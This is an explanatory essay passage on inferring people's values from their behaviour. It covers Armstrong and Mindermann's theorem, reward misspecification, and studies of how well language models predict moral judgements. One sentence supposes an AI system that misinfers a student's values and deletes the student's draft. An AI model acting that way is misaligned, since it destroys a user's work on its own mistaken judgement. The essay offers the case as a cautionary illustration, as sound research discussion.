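Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe typical situations in which particular values mattered. People in the three countries often thought of different behaviours for the same value. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the values they had been given for, even behaviours that only people from another country had mentioned.

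This partly supports the assumption of a shared grounding. People who recognise each other's examples may well agree on which of two actions is more helpful or more honest. But a modeller that collected its examples in one country could miss what people elsewhere think of first. Recognising an example is also easier than agreeing on how much it counts. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less. In Turkey, those who valued equality more were even slightly less likely to support equality between men and women.

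Even one person may not apply the same principles in every context. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that people prefer different principles for dividing things when they consider concrete examples than when they answer in the abstract. An agent trying to predict what someone will do should therefore ask them to compare particular cases, and be wary of definitions they give when nothing is at stake.

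### Duties that people won't trade

A weighted sum always allows a large enough gain in one value to make up for a loss in another. Some people don't treat all their values this way. Suppose an agent models a woman as giving honesty ten times the weight of comfort, and telling a lie loses one unit of honesty. The model predicts that she will lie for more than ten units of comfort. If she believes that lying is never acceptable, this prediction is wrong, and any other weight would also give a wrong prediction if the temptation were large enough.

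A modeller could try to imitate her by putting a huge weight on honesty, such as 10,000. That works for plain choices between a lie and the truth, but it makes the simulated person far too cautious when she isn't sure of her facts. A one-in-a-thousand risk of saying something false would count for as much as ten units of comfort, so she would be reluctant even to give a stranger directions.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their model has no ethical imperatives. It can include norms only through their consequences, such as the chance that someone notices a violation and punishes it. Such a model can't distinguish a visitor who leaves the tablets alone because taking them would be wrong from one who is afraid of being caught, even though the two will behave differently when nobody is watching.

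Osman and d'Inverno's framework can attach a value to an act itself as well as to its outcome, which leaves room for absolute duties. A modeller could treat these duties as limits and use weights for everything else, much as π-NoCCHIO puts obeying norms before completing the task. The modeller would still have to find out which considerations a particular person treats as limits. Everyday choices are poor evidence of this, because someone who would never lie and someone who would lie only for a large sum of money behave the same way unless they are offered that sum.

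## Why does behaviour not settle what someone values?

A large enough bribe would separate someone who never lies from someone who lies at a price. But a person who takes the bribe may still value honesty and have given in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two things. The reward is what an agent wants. The planner is the way the agent gets from its wants to its actions, including all its mistakes and biases. An observer sees only what they produce together:

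planner(reward) = behaviour

Someone's behaviour depends on both what they value (the reward) and how they turn those values into actions (the planner), so an observer can't work out either from behaviour alone. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or −3 and −4. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour.

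### One broken promise

Suppose Anna promises to visit the patient at three on Sunday. She starts a report for work at one and finishes it at five. The patient waits for her, but she doesn't come.

Anna's afternoon would look the same under either of two explanations. The visit may be worth 10 to her and the report 4, but she thought the report would take an hour. She expected to manage both, and each time she looked at the clock she thought she needed only ten more minutes. Or the visit may be worth only 1 to her, and she chose the report knowing it would take four hours.

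Armstrong and Mindermann add three "degenerate" explanations, which nobody would believe but which fit just as well. The table applies them to Anna.

| Explanation | What Anna wants | How she chooses | How a robot could help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planner | The visit (10) and the report (4) | Sensibly, but she underestimates how long work takes | Warn her at one o'clock |
| Careless about promises | The report (4) more than the visit (1) | Sensibly, with correct estimates | Let her work |
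| Greedy | 1 point for each thing she in fact did, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest score available now | It can't, since she already gets everything she wants |
| Reversed | −1 point for each thing she in fact did, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest score available now | Get her to do anything else |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions | It can't, since nothing matters to her |

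All five predict the same behaviour but call for different help. A robot with no grounds for choosing among rewards can do Anna a lot of harm. Whatever it does, under some reward that fits her behaviour, her loss is at least half the worst loss any robot could cause.

### Why more watching doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, the degenerate explanations fit. The greedy explanation, for example, fits if Anna gets a point for whatever she would do in each situation.

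Watching the simulated drivers in Shanghai on a new road could have helped because the modeller knew that they took their best route, but nobody knows whether Anna's choices are the best ones by her own values. Suppose a colleague warns her one Sunday that the report will take four hours, and she goes to see the patient. She may value promises and have only misjudged the time before, or the warning may have made her afraid that the colleague would think badly of her. An observer who rules out the second explanation is assuming something about how warnings affect people.

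### Why simplicity doesn't help either

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that produces everything Anna would do has a million lines. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour become such a program once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so together they can't be much shorter than a million lines. The empty explanation is the million-line program plus a line specifying that she wants nothing, and the greedy one needs only a few more lines. Both are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

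Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Adding two minus signs turns "Anna values promises and plans fairly well" into "Anna hates keeping promises and plans fairly badly", and both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of their behaviour has to describe these distortions, whereas the empty account includes no mistakes.

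This last step is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. If brains have separate parts for wanting and planning, the shortest program for Anna's behaviour might be the sensible explanation. The same argument would also seem to count against preferring simple laws in physics, since a "law of nature" that lists every event would fit the universe perfectly, yet physicists do well by preferring simple laws. But even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it may be shorter by only a few lines, and a difference that small can reverse in another programming language.

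### What the theorem does not show

The observer in the theorem predicts Anna perfectly and still can't tell what she values. A robot doesn't need to know her values if it only has to predict whether she will come on Sunday, but it does if it has to decide whether to remind, excuse or blame her. In practice, not knowing someone's values can also make predictions worse, because a real observer sees only a few situations and often relies on a person's values to guess what they will do in others.

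Behaviour is still useful evidence of what someone values, despite the theorem. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't supply them. Most people who know Anna would dismiss the three degenerate explanations at once. Choosing between the poor planner and the careless one is harder, and people who agree about almost everything else could disagree about it.

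### Assuming how people go wrong

The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. The simulated firefighters behaved this way, but Anna always underestimates, so her mistake isn't random.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a similar example. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the modeller assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

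Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such mistakes matter by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and optimism. When the modeller treated a biased person's errors as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. Knowing the kind of bias, but not its exact strength, was enough to do better than that.

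Given a correct model of how a person decides, most kinds of irrationality could make that person's values easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed makes the mistake of pulling out to overtake, which reveals the preference.

Chan and colleagues simulated people because they had no way to check inferences about what real people want. Asking participants would have required another assumption, about how people misreport their wants.

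A modeller could also derive people's errors from a general principle. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest treating people as making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A modeller would then give more weight to choices people made after long thought, and could infer a goal from a plan that failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem with simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea. They thought it extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. That objection applies if the modeller explains biases by what once helped people survive, but applies less if the modeller only assumes that thinking takes effort.

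### Learning the mistakes, asking and looking inside

A modeller could also learn what mistakes a person tends to make from tasks where it already knows the goal. If Anna always says dinner will take twenty minutes but it takes an hour, the modeller can allow for the same error when she promises to visit.

Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid to collect rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning on grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on other grids. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an imprecise planner, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. The method also assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues expect that real people have different biases in different tasks, so Anna might misjudge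 cooking times but know how long her reports take.

Even the simplest method, asking Anna whether she values promises, only gives the modeller more behaviour to interpret. The modeller still needs to know how her values lead to her answer, since she may want to be polite or may be deceiving herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

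It helps to combine what Anna says with what she does. Suppose she says she is sorry, sets an alarm for the next visit, and gives up a concert to make up for the one she missed. A poor planner who values promises would do all this, but someone careless about promises would have little reason to, unless they wanted to look reliable. If Anna also sets the alarm when nobody will know, it is less likely that she is just trying to look reliable. The theorem still applies, since the greedy explanation still fits if we add a point for each apology. But the modeller can now rely on weaker assumptions, such as that people don't usually go to trouble for things they don't care about.

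The modeller might also look at how the person decides. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has strong cards at poker, and her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program, the modeller might be able to tell which explanation was right from the code. For a person, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

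### Which ambiguities do harm

A reward is "partially identifiable" if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare data sources by the set of rewards each leaves possible, and ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use.

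Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what behaviour reveals about rewards under the standard models of choice, first assuming that the model is correct. If people make random errors, their complete behaviour reveals how they would rank every possible way of acting in the same environment. All the rewards consistent with that behaviour give the same ranking, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless in that environment. If people always choose what is best, their behaviour reveals the best actions but usually not how the others rank. This is enough to imitate them, but not to choose a second-best option when the best is unavailable.

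The ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose a camera watches the medicine cupboard and catches half of those who take tablets, and the tablets are worth 4 to each of three visitors:

| Visitor | If caught | If not caught | Average with a 50% risk | Average without a camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears being caught | −10 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Thinks taking them is wrong | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
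| Loves getting away with it | −1,000 | +990 | −5 | +990 |

With the camera on, a visitor who takes the tablets loses 5 on average and gains 4, so all three visitors leave them alone. Without the camera, only the visitor who thinks taking them is wrong still leaves them alone.

If the risk of being caught falls only from 50% to 49%, the thrill-seeker's average still rises from −5 to about +15. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well will differ as much as two rewards can. Few real visitors resemble the thrill-seeker, so a modeller that can rule out such extreme rewards is in a better position than the theorem implies.

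Behaviour can similarly fail to show whether someone is acting for a reward now or a reward later. Suppose someone keeps a promise, the other person always thanks them the next day, and anything a day away counts for 90% of its value. Thanks worth 10 tomorrow then count for 9 today, the same as an immediate satisfaction worth 9 at having kept their word, so either motive could explain the behaviour. We can tell the two apart only if the person's patience changes. If tomorrow came to count for half, the thanks would be worth 5 today and the satisfaction would still be worth 9.

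Skalse and Abate also ask how much misspecification, or error in the model of choice, is tolerable. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. If the modeller only needs to know which actions are best, the usual model of random errors tolerates a good deal, as long as in every situation the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Anna fails this condition whenever she has a deadline. If the modeller needs the full ranking, the usual model can be wrong only about how random people's choices are.

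None of the standard models can guarantee that the reward inferred from someone's behaviour is roughly correct if the modeller is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how actions lead to outcomes. These models assume that each extra day of delay reduces something's value by the same proportion, but people seem to discount more steeply at first and less steeply later. Small modelling mistakes don't always lead to large errors, though, and approximately correct models of people's biases were still useful in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

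### Falling short of one's own ethics

People often break rules they hold, which makes their ethics harder to infer from their behaviour. For example, two of Shah and colleagues' simulated agents want to reach a large reward, and a smaller one lies on the way. The naive agent gives in to temptation and stays at the smaller reward. The sophisticated agent expects to be tempted, so it takes a longer and more dangerous path around the smaller reward. A modeller that assumed both agents choose sensibly would conclude that the naive agent prefers the smaller reward, and would have trouble explaining the sophisticated agent's detour.

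People make such detours too. A visitor who gives the nurse the cupboard key before sitting with a patient in pain probably expects to be tempted and wants to resist. This is better evidence that the visitor holds a rule than a week of leaving the tablets alone. Failing to follow a rule is weaker evidence than it looks that someone doesn't hold it. The farmer seemed to have no duty to pay the cleaner because the cleaner was hard to catch. Mistaken beliefs, such as Little John's about who was poor, can also mislead an observer.

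Someone may also follow a norm only out of convenience or fear of punishment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast such a person with a feminist who upholds a norm of equality out of conviction. A care robot can't easily find out what people would do unwatched, because a visitor who knows that it reports to the nurse will behave as they would in front of a camera.

People also profess values they don't act on. A man might tell his family that everyone should give to the poor, but give only when others will hear of it. He may care about the poor and be weak-willed, or he may care about his reputation. Reputation is the simpler explanation and may well be right, but preferring simpler explanations would also lead us to condemn Anna. A modeller should record what he professes separately from what he practises, because the first better predicts what he will say in public and criticise in others,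 and the second better predicts his next gift.

Whether an act counts as a lapse also depends on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A modeller that learned from one group how people go wrong would apply that group's view to everyone.

Finally, people change their minds. Suppose a visitor used to fetch tablets whenever the patient asked, but stopped after a double dose made her ill. A model with fixed weights would average the two periods and describe someone who fetches the tablets about half the time, which was never true of this visitor. Detecting the change would not explain it, because the visitor may have learned that the tablets are dangerous, or may have come to care more about safety than about pleasing the patient. In the first case, the visitor would still fetch a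 harmless medicine whenever the patient asked.

### Are values a reward at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward is the wrong way to represent values in the first place. One of their objections concerns promises. A standard reward function gives a score to each action in each situation and adds up the scores:

total = R(situation 1, action 1) + R(situation 2, action 2) + …

If the description of the situation contains only the present, a reward function gives Anna at her desk the same score whether or not she promised to be elsewhere. Defenders of reward functions, cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, hold that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be expressed as maximising reward. For promises, the designer can add "has promised to visit at three" to the description. This works, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and old favours,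 insults and half-promises are harder to list than promises.

The modeller could score whole histories instead of single steps, which would cover every kind of promise. But then it could also score the history it observed 1 and all others 0, much like the greedy explanation of Anna's Sunday.

Another objection is that scoring options with a single number makes every pair comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, a small extra payment for moving would make moving the better option, and for many people it wouldn't. One remedy is to keep a separate score for each value and combine the scores only where the person does. A modeller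 could then report that it doesn't know what the person will choose because the person doesn't know either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. The weighted sums in the previous section are similar, but they use the same weights in every context and always produce an answer.

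Defenders of fixed rewards can explain some changes of mind as learning. On this view, people gradually discover stable wants they already have, so a modeller should aim at what people would want if they were better informed. This could fit the visitor who learned about the double dose. It is less convincing for someone who takes up an art to come to love it, or who stops wanting what an oppressive household never allows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the later wants here needn't be better informed than the earlier ones.

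They accept that a reward function can work in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a journey. The route choices and train tickets in the previous section fit that description, but choices about the medicine cupboard often don't. The alternatives still require assumptions about how people choose. A model that allows for promises, incomparable options and changes of heart can explain Anna's Sunday in more ways than a simple reward function can, so choosing among those explanations takes stronger assumptions or more kinds of evidence.

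## How well do language models predict what a particular person will judge right?

A robot that infers values from behaviour needs many observations of each person, because it starts with little more than its designers' assumptions. Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, including advice columns, court judgments, novels and quarrels between neighbours. Given one sentence about the patient's daughter, or a few of her past judgements, a model can immediately predict what she will think of the visitor who took the tablets.

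Models represent some of this moral knowledge in an orderly way. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 openly available models short scenes about care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the numbers a model computed internally while reading the relevant scenes and subtracted the average for the other scenes, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. These directions separated Reddit posts much as people had labelled them, though the models never saw the labels. When the researchers shifted a model's internal state along one of the directions, its moral judgements changed predictably. The structure was there before companies trained the models to be assistants, so it seems to come from human text. But a model that represents loyalty well may still be unable to predict how much the daughter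 cares about it.

Language models have also become good at predicting opponents in games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 adapted to more and less sophisticated opponents in a version of rock-paper-scissors, and did better than human players. The opponents were algorithms with no commitments to keep, so predicting them is closer to what the chess program does with its opponent than to modeling an ethical actor.

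### The majority, the spread and the person

Suppose 100 people hear that the visitor took the tablets because the patient was in pain, and 60 of them judge this acceptable. A modeller could try to predict the typical judgement, the way judgements are spread across the population, or the judgement of one person, such as the daughter. Doing well at one of these doesn't guarantee doing well at the others:

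| How the modeller answers | Majority verdict | Spread | Individuals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | Right | Wrong (100 to 0) | 60% |
| "Acceptable" at random, 60% of the time | Right | Right (60 to 40) | 52% |
| From accurate knowledge of each person | Right | Right | Up to 100% |

The 52% comes from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. A modeller that reproduces a population's disagreement perfectly can therefore predict the daughter's judgement less reliably than one that always predicts the majority view.

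### What most people would say

Language models do best at typical judgements, such as the American ratings of everyday behaviour that GPT-4.5 predicted so well. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asked whether models can also estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, which courts often have to decide. Models are trained on legal textbooks, so they might repeat what lawyers think. A model that sees two versions of a case side by side might also guess which answers the researcher wants, so Arbel used a new session for every answer and randomly assigned each session one version.

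In nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced the main patterns of three published experiments, including some that contradict the textbooks. When they judged whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to what people usually do than to costs and benefits. They also considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do. Arbel suggests that judges could use such simulations to check their intuitions, and that people who can't afford a mock jury could use them as a rough substitute. The simulations seem reasonable as a first check, because the alternative is often one judge's guess. But the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

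*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites work in which models forecast the average results of social science experiments. It also cites a replication of 156 experiments in which models often exaggerated the effects and were less reliable when the effect of one factor depended on another. In a third study, the models' average moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, but the two differed on most scenarios.

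A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still have large errors, because correlation ignores the level and range of the ratings. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 out of 6, and a model rates them 4, 4.5 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rates the worst act as highly as people rate the best one.

The answers can also depend on trivial details of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. Anyone who uses a model to predict a person's moral judgments should at least check that the prediction stays the same when the labels and order of the options change.

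### Whose majority?

A model's estimates of what most people think may be much more accurate for some countries than for others. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of GPT to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 90,000 people on six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The models tended to overestimate how important some values are to people, especially care, and to underestimate others, especially purity. In a conference summary, Zewail and colleagues report that the estimates were more accurate for Western societies, and that the models stereotyped non-Western ones, especially those in the Middle East.

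Asking the question in the person's own language may not make the prediction more accurate. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's moral answers in several languages with two large international surveys of values. The answers varied with the language but didn't reproduce the real differences between countries. The model's answers agreed most with survey responses from countries that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

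Suppose a visitor refuses to give the patient a capsule because it contains pork gelatine. A model that overestimates how much people in the visitor's country value care, and underestimates how much they value purity, would predict that the visitor would hand over the capsule to relieve the patient's pain. Correcting these estimates would help only partly. A robot that relied on nationality would still be using a stereotype, and could be wrong about the visitor because many people differ from their country's average.

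### The same verdict for different motives

A model can also predict a verdict correctly but be wrong about the reasons. Wu and Dreher used a published experiment in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated Dr Bauer's character and motives on a scale from 1 to 6.

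The researchers put the same questions to five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b from 2025. Each model answered 200 times for each version of the story, each time with a persona that specified age, gender and student status. The table shows how much the average rating changed, for the models and for the smaller group of people, when Dr Bauer reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

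| Rating of Dr Bauer | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acts from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acts from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wants to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but saw no more kindness in the report and slightly more hostility. Every model also rated the doctor more highly, but interpreted the report as a sign of wanting to help. People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer also judged the doctor's character more harshly, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. Part of the difference may be because many of the models' ratings were at or near the maximum.

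Getting motives wrong matters most when the situation changes. If it emerged that the two doctors were competing for the same promotion, people who already suspected some hostility might think much worse of Dr Bauer. A modeller that explained their approval by Dr Bauer's kindness would have less reason to expect this. Wu and Dreher didn't test such a change, but the problem resembles that of the three visitors who all left the tablets alone until someone removed the camera.

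The reasons behind a person's judgment also matter if a robot has to explain people to each other. If it gets the reasons wrong, it might tell a visitor that the patient's daughter admired the visitor's kindness in fetching the tablets, when she thought the visitor was doing a duty and trying to make the nurse look bad.

The personas made little difference. An age gap of almost 16 years changed a model's average ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.1. This could be accurate, since the published data don't include individual participants' ages and we can't tell from them how much age matters to real people. However, the two human groups differed by 0.34 points in how strongly they attributed a sense of duty to Dr Bauer. When the models received each group's version of the story and mix of personas, each model's ratings differed between the groups by at most 0.07. The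 human groups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what the models missed. Age, gender and student status are also a poor substitute for knowing what someone values.

### Where people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models reproduce the spread of people's judgements. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Models may have memorised posts from this forum, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from there. Each dilemma came with the verdicts of many commenters, 51,776 in all, and the researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. They then calculated:

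gap = |share of people who judge the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

If 60% of people accept what the visitor did and the model accepts it every time, the gap is 0.40.

The models' judgments were close to people's where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but the gap widened as agreement fell. For the GPT models, the gap averaged about 0.25 across all dilemmas and 0.34 across the most divided ones. In divided cases, even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Pooling the answers of all the models reduced the average gap to 0.22. Adding ages and genders to the prompts did not improve on the best single models.

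The models' explanations were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds and counted how often each came up:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

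Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people. But the models used the common values far too often and used others, such as inclusivity and communication, less often than people did.

To widen the range, the researchers gave the model a different value profile for each answer:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values, overall and for each topic, such as family or work.
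2. Draw a few values at random, with common ones more likely, and give them weights that add up to 1. One profile might be honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and fairness 0.2.
3. Ask the model to judge the dilemma by that profile.
4. Repeat with a new profile for each simulated person.

This reduced the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided dilemmas. The ten most common values now made up 51.3% of mentions. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, a standard list in psychology, gave no improvement, so the detail of the 60-value list seems to matter.

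The method had an advantage, because the researchers counted the values in explanations for the same dilemmas they used to test it. It may do less well with a community whose explanations nobody has collected. It also draws the profiles at random, so it can represent some people putting honesty first but can't show whether the daughter is one of them. To predict her judgement, the modeller would need her own profile, which again means learning one person's weights.

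The models in this study are old, ranging from Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5, both from early 2024, to o3-mini from January 2025. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowness in somewhat newer models. The researchers described two patients who both needed the only available kidney and asked who should get it. Over 14 such pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the most common choice. The researchers gave each pair to each model 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own most common choice, depending on the model.

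Models often based their decision on a single consideration. In a related test, people usually gave age more weight than drinking habits, but could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health or drinking. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, which people did in nearly every kind of case.

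Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect one model's answers to vary as much as a crowd's. Their reason is that a hospital or company would use a single model again and again, so its answers would replace the range of answers different people would have given.

### Twenty decisions about kidneys

The same study directly tested whether a model can learn one person's moral priorities. It used data from an earlier experiment in which 132 people each decided 40 kidney cases. Each case gave the two patients' ages, how much they drank and how many people depended on them. The researchers showed a language model 20 of a person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person.

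For comparison, the researchers fitted two simple programs to the same 20 decisions, separately for each person. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of questions such as "Is patient A under 40?" The other was a small neural network. In one version of the task, people had to choose a patient, while in the other they could flip a coin instead.

| Method | Correct, patient A or B | Correct, with coin flip allowed |
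|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, no examples (average) | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| Eight language models, 20 examples (average) | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Best language model, 20 examples | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| Decision tree | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | 82.4% | 76.1% |

In the simpler version, the best language model predicted about 13 of the 20 decisions correctly, and the small network predicted 16 or 17. The examples hardly helped the language models, and four of the eight did slightly worse with them than without. The people's inconsistency can't explain the language models' failure, because the same 20 decisions were regular enough for the network to predict most of them without any training on text about ethics or kidneys.

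The study doesn't establish why the language models failed, but their own fixed priorities may have outweighed the examples. The models learned more when the researchers trained them on people's decisions instead of showing them examples in a prompt. Training on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58.0% to 76.7% on the remaining decisions. A decision tree or small network trained on the same pooled data was about as accurate.

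However, pooling teaches a model what the group tends to do rather than what one member thinks. The small network did better with 20 decisions from a single person (82.4%) than with everyone's pooled decisions (76.6%), although the two tests used different cases. The decision tree did about equally well both ways. Training also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

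The task favoured the simple programs, because three numbers described each patient completely. If a case mentioned that a patient had once donated a kidney to a stranger, a decision tree fitted to age, drinking and dependents would have to ignore it, while a language model could take it into account. A robot could use a language model to identify the considerations in a described situation, and a small program fitted to the daughter's decisions to weigh them.

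The best language models of late 2026 might also do better than the eight in this test, which came out in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from the examples, going from 58.5% to 64.2%, which is still far below 82%.

### Learning about a person from an interview

Twenty decisions about kidneys reveal little about the rest of a person's life. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried a much richer source. They built models of 1,052 people from long interviews about their lives, and had a language model answer surveys as each person would. The results allow for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

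relative accuracy = model's accuracy / how often people repeat their own answers two weeks later

In the original study, the models reached 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour. Park and colleagues have since compared several sources of information in a 2026 revision:

| What the model knows about the person | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% |
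| Survey answers | 82% |
| Interview | 83% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% |

An interview clearly helps, but its score of 86% is less impressive given that a few demographic facts already give 74%. Combining the interview with a survey added little to either, which suggests that the benefit of more information levels off. Interviews and surveys also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. The co-author Michael Bernstein accepts in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview falls far short of capturing a whole person, but thinks it is enough for a sense of their attitudes.

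Researchers now call such models of individuals "digital twins". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results for a larger collection, Twin-2K-500, which has more than 500 answers from each of over two thousand people. Twins built from these data predicted 71.7% of new answers. That is 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested. So a model can predict most of a person's answers and still miss how that person reacts when the situation changes.

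It is unclear how far these results apply to moral judgement. The surveys cover many subjects, and the study by Park and colleagues also included economic games, but neither tests how someone judges a particular act. Interviews may also be better for predicting a person's attitudes than for predicting how they make trade-offs. Someone who talks for two hours will probably reveal their politics and how they feel about their family, but is unlikely to mention how many drinks a day would outweigh a ten-year age difference.

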